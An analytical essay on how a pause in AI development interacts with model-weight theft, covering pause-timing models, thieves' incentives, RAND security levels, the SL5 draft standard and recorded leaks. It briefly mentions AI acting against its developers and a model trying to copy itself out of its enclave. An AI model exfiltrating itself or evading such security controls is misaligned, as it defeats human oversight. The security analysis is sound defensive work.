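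This is close to the opposite of Bostrom's result, mainly because Gan and Bostrom make different assumptions about safety research. Gan's basic scenario assumes that research productivity stays constant and that everything learned early also protects later models. A 12-month pause then works best at the very start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Tripling productivity by the end of the period does not change the best date. If, in addition, half of early knowledge becomes useless for the final models, the best start moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent. Bostrom assumes a far larger jump in productivity, from cutting risk by 5 percent a year to cutting it by 70 percent a year. That is about 23 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, though only for a few months.

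Gan's *w* represents AI acting against its developers, and he assumes that safety research reduces it. Alignment research does not prevent theft, so theft needs a separate term. If the annual chance of escape were 5 percent and every escape were catastrophic, this would add about 0.004 to the risk each month, far less than the 0.117 reduction from pausing early. But that reduction is large because the scenario starts from a 75 percent risk. If the risk at full speed were 5 percent, within the range of medians that Gan cites from surveys of AI researchers, a month of early pause would reduce it by only about 0.004, and the risk of escape would cancel that reduction.

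Gan also finds that a pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Chips accumulate during the pause, so the developer then passes through the most dangerous levels of ability faster. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points for this reason alone, while one that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The result depends on the assumption that each step up in ability is no more dangerous when it happens faster. Forethought's argument about accumulated chips contradicts that assumption.

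### Agreements that weaken as chips accumulate

The companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries. The follower is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. It initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas, which run out as the gap closes. If both countries pause, the gap stays the same while their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

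Each country therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, and needs more intensive monitoring to deter it. Gan assumes that governments will pay for monitoring only up to what they gain from the agreement. In his example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

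The dates depend on payoffs, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of their values. He also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in his simulation the leader still reaches the final level first after a scheduled restart at month 36. The estimated benefit of a pause also depends heavily on assumptions. A two-year joint pause leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger for everyone, but a 79 percent chance if the other country's programme continues and carries its own risk.

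The model's mechanism is more robust than its dates, because extra chips shorten the time a cheating party needs to catch up, regardless of the payoffs. The model does not include theft, which would let the follower skip the catch-up.

### How long the secret is worth keeping

Guarding a model's weights keeps its capabilities from others only until they can train an equally capable model. If the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer limited to 1/*R* of the original computation can match the model after ln *R* / ln *g* years. For example, if a model was trained with 10^26 operations and a rival is limited to 10^24, *R* is 100, and the rival needs about 4.2 years if *g* is 3 or about 11 years if *g* is 1.5. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also caps training runs at 10^24 operations, so a run that complies with the treaty could match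 the model by then.

A rival with more chips would get there sooner. One that could afford 10^25 operations would need only 2.1 years at the threefold rate.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines it with a hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year for the same money. At those rates, a model of fixed ability would become a hundred times cheaper in about 3.4 years. More recent estimates of how fast the required computation falls are higher but vary widely. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Direct comparisons between models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) give estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

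| Annual fall in computation needed | Years until 10^24 operations match 10^26 | Chance of an escape by then, if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 44% |
| 2-fold | 6.6 | 29% |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 19% |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 10% |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 6% |

Threefold is at the bottom of the August range, so secrecy would probably stay useful for less than four years if research continued freely. The chance of an escape is lower in the faster cases only because secrecy would stop being useful sooner.

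A pause would itself change the rate of algorithmic progress, and the evidence on how much is mixed. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading models and estimated the computation used to develop each. Half would still have been possible under a cap of eight advanced chips, or under a cap equal to the computation used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. He concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

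However, Barnett's result is based on a count of inventions, and some inventions help far more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes that help more as training runs get larger. If that is right, part of the measured progress came from larger runs, and capping their size would slow it even if researchers kept inventing.

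Restricting research directly should slow progress further, though none of these estimates measures by how much. If the restrictions halved progress on a logarithmic scale, a threefold annual fall would become about 1.7-fold, and the 4.2 years would become 8.4. Slowing the fall to 1.5-fold a year would require removing nearly two thirds of that progress. AI systems that automate research would speed progress up, especially if the pause left them in use. Successful limits on research would delay rivals from building an equally capable model, but the developer would then have to protect the weights for about a decade instead of a few years.

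## How a pause changes the reward for stealing a model

Thieves choose their targets, and a pause that keeps one model at the frontier for years may make it a better target. A fixed annual chance of escape doesn't capture this, because it implies that theft happens at a steady rate, like fire or flood. Published work on why people steal model weights mostly assumes that development continues, so applying it to a pause takes a good deal of inference.

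### The thief's calculation

Let *q* be the chance that an attempted theft succeeds and *v* the value of the model to the thief per month. That value lasts for *T* months, until the thief could get an equally good model in some other way. The attempt costs *C*, and *F* is the expected punishment, meaning the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. The thief's expected gain is

*q* × *v* × *T* − *C* − *F*.

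The importance of *T* is well established in published arguments. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that stolen frontier weights add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. *Lock down the labs*, in *Situational Awareness*, argues that the theft of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is a minor concern compared with the theft of AGI.

Suppose a model stays at the frontier for 6 months in a race and for 36 months in a pause, and each of those months is worth $50 million to a thief. The thief has a 10 percent chance of getting the model and expects a punishment equivalent to losing $50 million. The attempt costs $10 million, the upper limit that *Security Forecast* (Dean 2025) gives for a standard operation by a state intelligence agency. The thief loses $30 million on average in the race (30 − 10 − 50) and gains $120 million on average in the pause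 (180 − 10 − 50). To break even, the thief needs a 20 percent chance of success in the race but about 3 percent in the pause.

Apart from Dean's budget, these numbers are invented, and the sixfold difference in *T* is probably close to the worst case. A thief who succeeds 30 months into the pause gets only the last six months. The monthly value may also fall, for example because defenders fix the software flaws that a stolen model would exploit. If it fell by 10 percent a month, 36 months would be worth only about twice as much as six months. *T* hardly matters to a group that wants the model's help with a single biological weapon, because the group needs the model only once.

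A pause also makes slow thefts worthwhile. Dean measures security by whether a given attacker could steal the weights in under two months. Suppose a developer limits its outgoing connections so that copying the weights unnoticed takes a year. In the race, a better model appears before the thief finishes, but in the pause the thief still has two years to use the copy. The limits would have to be much stricter to protect the model during a pause as well. *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on the AI 2040 plan, describes data centres with so little bandwidth that copying a model out would take decades.

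A pause may also change when a thief chooses to act. Banerjee says a thief might have only one chance, because companies would tighten security after a theft, although he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. During a race, a thief with one chance has a reason to wait for next year's better model, but a pause removes that reason. This suggests that the first weeks of a late pause could be especially dangerous, before the developer has had time to improve its defences.

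### Rival states

In published work, states have the strongest motive to steal a model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that American companies' internal models will attract Beijing because they are likely to be good at software engineering and scientific research. Banerjee also sees the most value in unreleased models that speed up AI research. In his example, a model that makes research five times as fast lets a lagging country overtake the leader. If the leader has paused and stopped using its model to speed up research, only a thief outside the pause would benefit from the speed-up.

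A state can also be patient. Dean's most capable attackers, following a scale from the research organisation RAND, have up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people and several years. A pause gives an operation of that length time to finish, whereas during a race newer models may make its target outdated first.

However, a pause may weaken the motive to steal, since a stopped leader is less threatening and a state that no longer fears falling further behind has less need of the leader's model. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that the motive to race can weaken in a similar way, because winning is worth less and losing is less bad if a rival can easily steal the winner's weights. Better security could therefore encourage countries to race.

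A pause changes a rival's reward for stealing a model only if the rival believes that the leader has stopped. Barnett and Scher (2025) think in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a halt by the United States alone would be a clear and costly signal of how seriously it takes the risks. They also list as an open question whether strong security is harmful because it stops other countries from seeing what a developer is doing. A suspicious government might send spies to check on the pause, and spies with enough access to check might also be able to steal the weights.

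A state inside an international agreement has more to lose if others discover that it stole a model. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that under some conditions a moratorium is in each state's own interest. A state in that position would endanger an agreement it wants to keep if it stole a model. Scher and colleagues propose responding first with diplomacy and sanctions, which could escalate to disrupting the offender's AI project. They would also rely on whistleblowers, who might include the engineers a state needs to run a stolen model.

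Still, the chance of discovery may be small. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a secret passphrase into its model and later use it to recognise a stolen copy, but the developer would first need access to that copy. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post, reports an argument by antra, a contributor to Anima Labs, that AI is unusually hard to contain because it is useful even in secret. Weapons of mass destruction have little everyday use, and a state must reveal them to benefit much from them.

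Limits on chips reduce what a thief can do with the weights. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model compressed to one byte per weight, but not one stored at two bytes per weight. A thief could therefore run the compressed model for a few users, which might be enough to plan an attack, but could not run the thousands of copies that would greatly speed up AI research.

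A state that hid chips before the agreement began could do more with a stolen model. *Introducing Plan A* expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and cites an estimate that a country using the other 1.5 percent would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Stolen weights might shorten that time, since the secret project could skip some of the training. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that about 99 percent of relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Antra, by contrast, thinks that many chips are already untracked and that regulation would push more of them onto grey and black markets.

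### Companies

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. The original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond by releasing its best model. But a developer that has withdrawn a model because it is dangerous can't do this. A pause on deployment could therefore leave a thief as the only seller, although selling to customers would make the theft easy to detect. A company that stole a model would probably do better to use it privately for its own research.

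Some companies already copy their rivals through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of a rival's. If a pause leads the rival to take its model out of service, they can no longer do this, and a few might turn to stealing the weights. Breaking into a data centre is a much bigger step than sending many queries, and there is no direct evidence that companies would take it.

The main published proposal for increasing the punishment comes from a 2026 article in Just Security about copying by Chinese laboratories. It argues that companies' technical defences will not deter the laboratories and calls for sanctions, including through the American government's Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms. That threat may be weaker during an international pause, because a company that is not allowed to train large models needs fewer advanced chips and so loses less if the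 United States refuses to sell them. However, if the company's own government has joined the pause, it also has to fear prosecution at home.

### Criminals

A criminal group can use a stolen model, sell it or demand a ransom for not publishing it. Banerjee suggests that a state might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but he isn't sure they would be worth that much. In a race, the seller has only months to find a buyer. A pause gives the seller more time, and probably more buyers, since states that want a better model can't expect one to come onto the market soon. The ransom might rise too, because the damage from publication would last longer.

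Criminals have fewer resources than states. Dean credits the best criminal groups with a budget of up to $1 million, about ten experienced professionals and several months. A pause would not directly increase these resources, though a higher price for a stolen model might persuade somebody to finance a larger attempt. But criminals are harder to deter with the threat of ending an agreement, because they gain nothing from the agreement. Police in different countries might cooperate more closely during an international pause, but this is speculation.

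### Insiders

An insider already has some of the access that other thieves must buy or gain by breaking in. Dean assumed in 2025 that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company could work with its model weights. He also assumed that a rival state had compromised about 0.5 percent of the employees with access to research secrets, roughly the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project. If the same rate applied independently to each person with access to the weights, the chance of at least one spy would be over 99 percent among 1,000 people, 63 percent among 200 and about 10 percent among 20.

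A late pause could raise or lower these figures. If the developer stores the model and leaves only 20 people with access, the chance that at least one of them is a spy would be 18 percent even if resentment doubled the rate of disloyalty to 1 percent. That is far below the figure for a large staff. A developer that keeps using the model for safety research would find it harder to reduce access this much. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes an arrangement in which researchers can't see or copy the weights directly, so more people could work with a model without each being able to steal it.

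Some insiders would act from conviction. Banerjee lists ideological release as a motive for theft, though he means activist hackers rather than staff. An engineer who thinks the pause is causing avoidable deaths, or that the government has taken control of the technology, might publish the weights. In a race, the same engineer would have less reason to do so, because they could expect the public to get something as good within months. Employees who thought the company was moving too fast become less of a worry during a pause, because they have got what they wanted.

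Other employees would leave. A departing engineer can't memorise a trillion weights, but remembers how the company trained the model and how the model is protected. In a long pause, people whose work has stopped have more reason to go, possibly to a developer outside the agreement. As a precedent for discouraging such moves, Barnett and Scher cite the programmes that gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. Paying researchers to stay would be expensive, but probably much cheaper than the training runs a paused company no longer has to pay for.

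### Money and access on the defender's side

Little has been published about a paused company's finances, so this part is mostly inference. A training-only moratorium might help the company, because it could keep selling its existing models without paying to train new ones. It could also use the time to improve security, as Anthropic planned to do during its own delay. But a model in service has to run on many servers, and it could be stolen from any of them.

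Taking the model out of service reverses both effects. The developer can delete the working copies, keep an encrypted one offline and let very few people near it, so a thief would have to break into a building instead of a network. But the model then earns nothing, so guarding it becomes a pure expense for a company that may already be short of money. An insolvent developer might sell the weights with its other assets. A government that orders a late pause would therefore be wise to pay for the security itself. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended prototyping protection for weights in a government facility, which could be a start.

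Spending more on security would not guarantee that model weights stay safe. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* points out that the United States spent more than $50 billion on the F-35 fighter aircraft's intellectual property alone, and China still stole many of the plans. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* argues that protecting AI weights from foreign states would require unprecedented security, and compares the task to building Los Alamos, the secret town where scientists developed the atomic bomb.

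A pause gives the defender time. Dean forecast that a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to go from stopping criminal groups to stopping the most capable states. If that is right, and nobody steals the model in the first year, it would be well protected for the last two years of a 36-month pause.

The AI 2040 plan would leave companies with less to protect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies could then concentrate their security on the weights. Published methods would make the weights less valuable to a thief with enough chips to train a similar model, but a thief with few chips would want them as much as before.

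### A pause by one country and a pause by many

The 36 months in the example depend on almost everyone stopping. If only one country paused, its nearest rival might catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate for the United States and China, or in 12 months, as Gan assumes. Either way, a rival that kept training would not gain three years from a theft, and neither would criminals if foreign developers kept releasing open-weight models. An international pause keeps stolen weights valuable for much longer, but it can also include chip controls and penalties that a single country would struggle to impose.

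The table applies the invented figures from the example to a state considering a theft. The last two rows each change one further assumption about the international pause.

| Situation | Assumption | Expected gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | *T* = 6 months | −$30 million | Illustrative |
| One country pauses | *T* = 12 months | $0 | Gan's assumed catch-up time |
| International pause | *T* = 36 months | $120 million | Inference, if nearly all developers stop |
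| International pause, monitored chips | *v* falls to $10 million a month | −$24 million | Scher and colleagues propose the chip limit; the fall in value is a guess |
| International pause, heavier penalties | *F* rises to $200 million | −$30 million | Scher and colleagues propose sanctions; the amount is a guess |

On these figures, either control would cancel the extra reward for theft that an international pause creates. But a state that never joined the pause might face much weaker penalties, and inspectors would have no right to look for its chips. Cancelling the extra reward would then depend mostly on export controls, which would do little to stop a thief who needs only a few chips.

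## Expert assessments of whether model weights can be protected

Nobody has measured how likely an attempt to steal a paused model would be to succeed, so the best evidence is the judgement of security experts, who compare a company's defences with what different attackers can do. Many of them use a five-level scale that RAND (2024) introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

### How RAND built the scale

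RAND's researchers listed 38 routes that could bring a thief closer to a model's weights, drawing on reports of past attacks on many kinds of computer system and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts worked at leading AI companies, and six were information security specialists in government. The researchers included a route only if they had evidence that somebody had used it or, failing that, support from several experts.

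The routes to stealing model weights fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary computer security, such as outdated software, stolen passwords, flaws in login systems and forgotten copies of sensitive files. The other five are weaknesses specific to AI; eavesdropping and access to isolated networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. A company can't make up for a gap in one category by spending more on another, because even excellent software protection won't stop an employee from carrying a copy out of the building.

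The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each route was for each class. The experts suggested corrections to draft scores and debated them at workshops. Each defence belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers could use the route it blocks. Eight of the 38 routes are probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals may leave all eight undefended.

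| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
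| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND describes systems at SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers they are designed for, but says only that SL5 systems "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of theirs.

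Each feasibility score rates a single step towards the weights, taken by one operation against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. A real theft may need several steps against stronger defences, and an attacker may try more than once. The scores are therefore not probabilities of theft, and a model of pause length can't use them as the annual chance of escape.

The experts agreed fairly closely about weaker attackers but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to a few dozen, and whether limits on outgoing data are worth the inconvenience. The disagreement about states makes a late pause harder to plan, because states are the attackers most able to keep trying for years.

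Experts widely agreed that insiders are a serious risk and that confidential computing would help a great deal. Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. It wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024, though Anthropic has since published a paper with the research firm Pattern Labs on using it to run AI models.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level in its framework, and that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states. It thought developing and installing the missing defences might take about five years.

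### What SL5 would require

RAND offered its levels as rough benchmarks, not a complete standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from leading AI companies, is trying to write a standard for the top level. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), sets out the requirements that take longest to meet.

Under the draft, a developer would train and run its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be stored in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building and able to run only software that the developer had tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave an enclave, so copying the weights out would take impractically long even if nobody noticed. Larger amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted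 drives.

The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have shielding against stray radio signals, no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. The developer would assign every job to one of five grades of background check and monitoring, and two people would have to approve any important operation on the weights.

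These rules would slow research. Engineers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave, and a company that trains one model across several data centres might have to stop doing so because the sites exchange too much data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the sites could exchange drives once a day instead, but call the idea speculative. To limit the slowdown, they would let experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network under looser rules.

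The industry's workforce is another obstacle, Thiergart said in the conference talk *Security* (2025). Many technical employees are not American citizens, government clearances take too long, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. She also thought dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

Some of what the draft requires does not exist yet. Current AI chips don't fully protect weights from an attacker who controls the surrounding computer, and their makers' security promises exclude physical attacks. Nobody has a reliable way to detect data that an attacker has designed to corrupt a model. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private background checks are good enough without government help, or whether a company's certification of its own buildings means much. The draft doesn't yet include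 defences aimed specifically at a model that tries to copy itself out, which they leave for a later version.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower task. It concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build SL5 centres that only run trained models. The design uses one-way data links, strict separation between parts of the system, and mathematical proofs that key components behave as intended. Users would have to accept few connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and trials. Fixed software is less of a drawback during a pause, when the developer isn't releasing new models. The centres still need detailed design and prototyping, so RAND's conclusion remains a judgement about what engineers could build.

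Government standards are less advanced. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST, 2026), a draft published in July by the American standards agency, compares threats to AI data centres with existing defences and makes basic recommendations. The agenda of a workshop that month (NIST, 2026) included talks on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

The newest public estimate comes from a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at SL3 can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also places the leading companies at roughly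 SL3.

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might be starting on SL4, while others were much further behind. If these estimates are comparable, the leading companies barely moved up the scale in a year and a half, while their models became far more capable. However, people may apply the scale differently, and outsiders can't check what the anonymous sources saw.

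In their own safety policies, companies mostly commit to less than SL5. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to secure model weights in 11 of the policies it compared, but the level of security varies considerably. IFP noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase the ability to cause a mass-casualty event. It also found that OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures, even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. In its 2025 policy, Google DeepMind recommended about SL4 for AI that can do AI research with almost no human involvement.

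Anthropic has made stronger claims about its security than most AI companies. It described itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", as quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*. But it had narrowed its security standard shortly before having to meet it.

According to the same post, SL3 was appropriate for the models available at the time, because criminals who stole one might publish it. The post argues that only SL5 would give real assurance, but that a careful company shouldn't adopt it unilaterally, partly because less careful rivals would catch up. An international pause would remove most of that objection, since the rivals would have stopped too.

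None of these estimates depends on a count of known thefts, which could be far too low. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a particular model, and that only one such theft in ten would have become public by now. Hearing of no theft would lower that chance only to about 18 percent.

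Experts are therefore more reliable when they identify a missing defence than when they judge the defences sufficient. If employees keep weights on their laptops, a reviewer can be confident that the company has not reached SL4. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have missed something, and RAND advises assuming that states have methods the public doesn't know about. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign thief who has to work in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government.

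### Why ideas are harder to guard

A thief who can't get a model's weights may still learn how the developer made them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's scale to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It identifies 44 ways these insights could leak and defines five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker.

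Weights are easier to guard than insights about training, partly because the file is so large. If an enclave capped outgoing data at about 63 kilobytes per second, copying a two-terabyte model would take a year, but a hundred-page description of the training method would get out in about four seconds. People can also carry an insight out in their memory, pass it on in a brief conversation, or pick it up from a glimpse of a screen.

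The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee might give something away by accident at a conference. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The two lowest security levels require little more than good ordinary practice. The two highest would involve isolated buildings, government-style background checks and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and companies might need government help to achieve them.

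A developer that wants to protect its insights also has to protect its weights, because the weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Protecting the weights doesn't require protecting the insights, so a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

During a pause, leaked insights would mostly help a non-participant that has the chips to train its own model. Suppose a rival would need 4.2 years of algorithmic progress to match the paused model with its existing chips. If leaked insights saved it two of those years, it could match the model in 2.2 years without stealing the weights. Such leaks could also happen in an early pause, but the resulting model would be less dangerous.

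Compartmentalisation also conflicts with one purpose of a late pause, which is to let many researchers study how to make strong models safe. Kokotajlo's proposal to publish everything except the weights would resolve the conflict by giving up secrecy about methods. This is reasonable only if limits on chips prevent non-participants from using the published methods.

### Storage, research and public service

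How well a developer can protect a model during a pause depends on how it uses the model. In its 2024 study, RAND assumed that customers need to reach a model online at almost any time, which makes strict isolation difficult. A company that has stopped offering the model to customers no longer has this problem.

A stored model needs no network connection and hardly any staff. The developer can encrypt the weights, divide the key among several people and put the drives in a guarded vault. SL5 also forbids any backup method for recovering the key, so losing the key would destroy the model, though for a very dangerous model that may be better than theft.

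The hard part is finding every other copy of the weights first, because one missed copy would defeat the purpose of the vault. In 2025, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. The developer would have to erase those, along with any backups and copies on rented servers, before the vault could offer much protection.

Safety researchers need to use the protected models, so secure storage alone is not enough. The enclaves in the SL5 draft would let them retrain a model or study its internals, but their code would have to be tested and signed before they could run it there. Many other researchers could work without direct access to the weights, by sending questions into the enclave and receiving text back.

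The cap on outgoing data limits how many people can receive the model's text at once. If each person receives 200 characters per second, or about 200 bytes, a cap of 63 kilobytes per second would serve about 300 people. That is enough for a research programme but far too few for a commercial product.

A million simultaneous users would need 200 megabytes per second. A thief who took over that connection could copy a two-terabyte model in under three hours. Dividing the traffic among 100 sites would raise the time to more than 11 days at each site, but the developer would then have 100 copies to guard. These figures don't account for any other defence, such as monitoring that might catch the thief, but they show why a bandwidth limit that works well for a small group fails for a popular service.

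The SL5 draft allows no public connections, so a developer that followed it could not sell access to the model. If a training-only moratorium began after models had become dangerous, governments would have to take those models off the market or accept that companies would protect them less well than the draft requires.

### Why a sudden pause may start with weak protection

A company cannot reach SL5 quickly, however much it spends. Chip makers have to add security features while designing a chip, long before anyone can use it. Secure buildings take years to plan and construct, and a company also needs time to vet employees and find suppliers it can trust. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody will be able to add these protections at short notice once they are urgently needed.

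Estimates of the time required range from a few months to several years, mainly because they start from different points. RAND's estimate of five years from 2024 included time to develop defences that did not yet exist. Dean's estimate of about 12 months assumed a top-priority government effort at a company that could already stop criminal groups. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to (three to six months, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). That would first require years of preparation, which the Task Force hopes to complete by 2028 or 2029.

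The delay in reaching SL5 matters a good deal if weaker defences are much easier to break. The table illustrates this for a three-year pause, using invented annual chances of escape of 20 percent until the developer reaches SL5 and 1 percent afterwards.

| When the developer reaches SL5 | Chance of an escape during the pause |
|---|---|
| Before the pause begins | 3% |
| After 6 months | 13% |
| After 12 months | 22% |
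| Not during the pause | 49% |

If the developer needs 6 or 12 months to prepare the new defences, most of the risk comes before they are ready. The developer could reduce that risk by immediately shutting the model down and putting the weights in secure storage, which needs little special hardware. But it then could not use the model for safety research or for defence against attacks, which are two of the main reasons for pausing late.

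The prototype government facilities that IFP recommends would run models but not train them from scratch. If these facilities were ready in advance, they could serve as emergency sites for a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and IFP doubts that companies would build them without government support. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't.

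An early pause would give engineers time to build better defences before there was a catastrophic model to steal.

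## Recorded leaks, thefts and copying of AI models

The public record of lost AI models includes a few leaks of weights and several thefts of confidential documents, but companies most often report distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a competitor's model. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and a pause affects it differently from theft.

### Leaked weights

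The best-known leak was of LLaMA, a family of language models made by Meta. In February 2023, Meta began giving the models' weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted them on the message board 4chan, and Meta could not get them back. LLaMA could not have caused a catastrophe, and Meta itself published the weights of the next version that July. But a developer that shared a dangerous model with outside safety researchers during a late pause would run the same risk of a leak.

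A similar leak followed in January 2024. The French developer Mistral had given an older model to some early customers, and an employee of one of them posted a compressed copy online. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that the copy was genuine and said it carried a watermark. A watermark helps only if someone finds the copy, and a spy agency would try to keep a stolen copy hidden.

### Insiders and intruders

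In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had begun copying confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal account in May 2022, and Google did not discover this until around the end of 2023. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models while preparing to join OpenAI.

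In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its staff that April. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in July 2024.

There is no public evidence that any of these people took model weights. Other thieves have stolen access to a model instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They had no copy of the model, so cancelling the key would have ended their access.

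### What an empty record is worth

No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. This is weak evidence of safety, because most well-resourced state attacks probably never become public, and a company that discovers a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its intruder.

The table shows how likely it is that the public would know of no theft if five leading developers had each guarded weights that somebody wanted for four years. It uses the same three annual risks used earlier to illustrate the chance of escape during a pause.

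| Annual risk of theft per developer | No known theft, if every theft comes out | No known theft, if one in ten comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | 90% |
| 20% | 1% | 67% |

The lack of recorded thefts would nearly rule out an annual theft risk of 20 percent if every theft became public. But if only one in ten did, there would probably be no recorded thefts even at that risk. Even a complete record might understate the risk during a long pause, when a frontier model would be a more attractive target.

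### How distillation copies a model

Distillation is easier to detect than theft because the requests pass through services that the developer can monitor. The copier sends many prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. The copier then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adjusting the student's weights to raise the probability it gives to the teacher's next token.

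The student usually knows language and facts well from its own pretraining. It learns from the teacher's answers how to plan a long task, use a software tool or check its own work. Learning these skills by trial and error takes many failed attempts, and the teacher's developer has already paid to run them.

Copiers can also use the teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. DeepSeek could then use the grades as rewards in training its own model. Other prompts have the teacher model write new exercises for training the student model.

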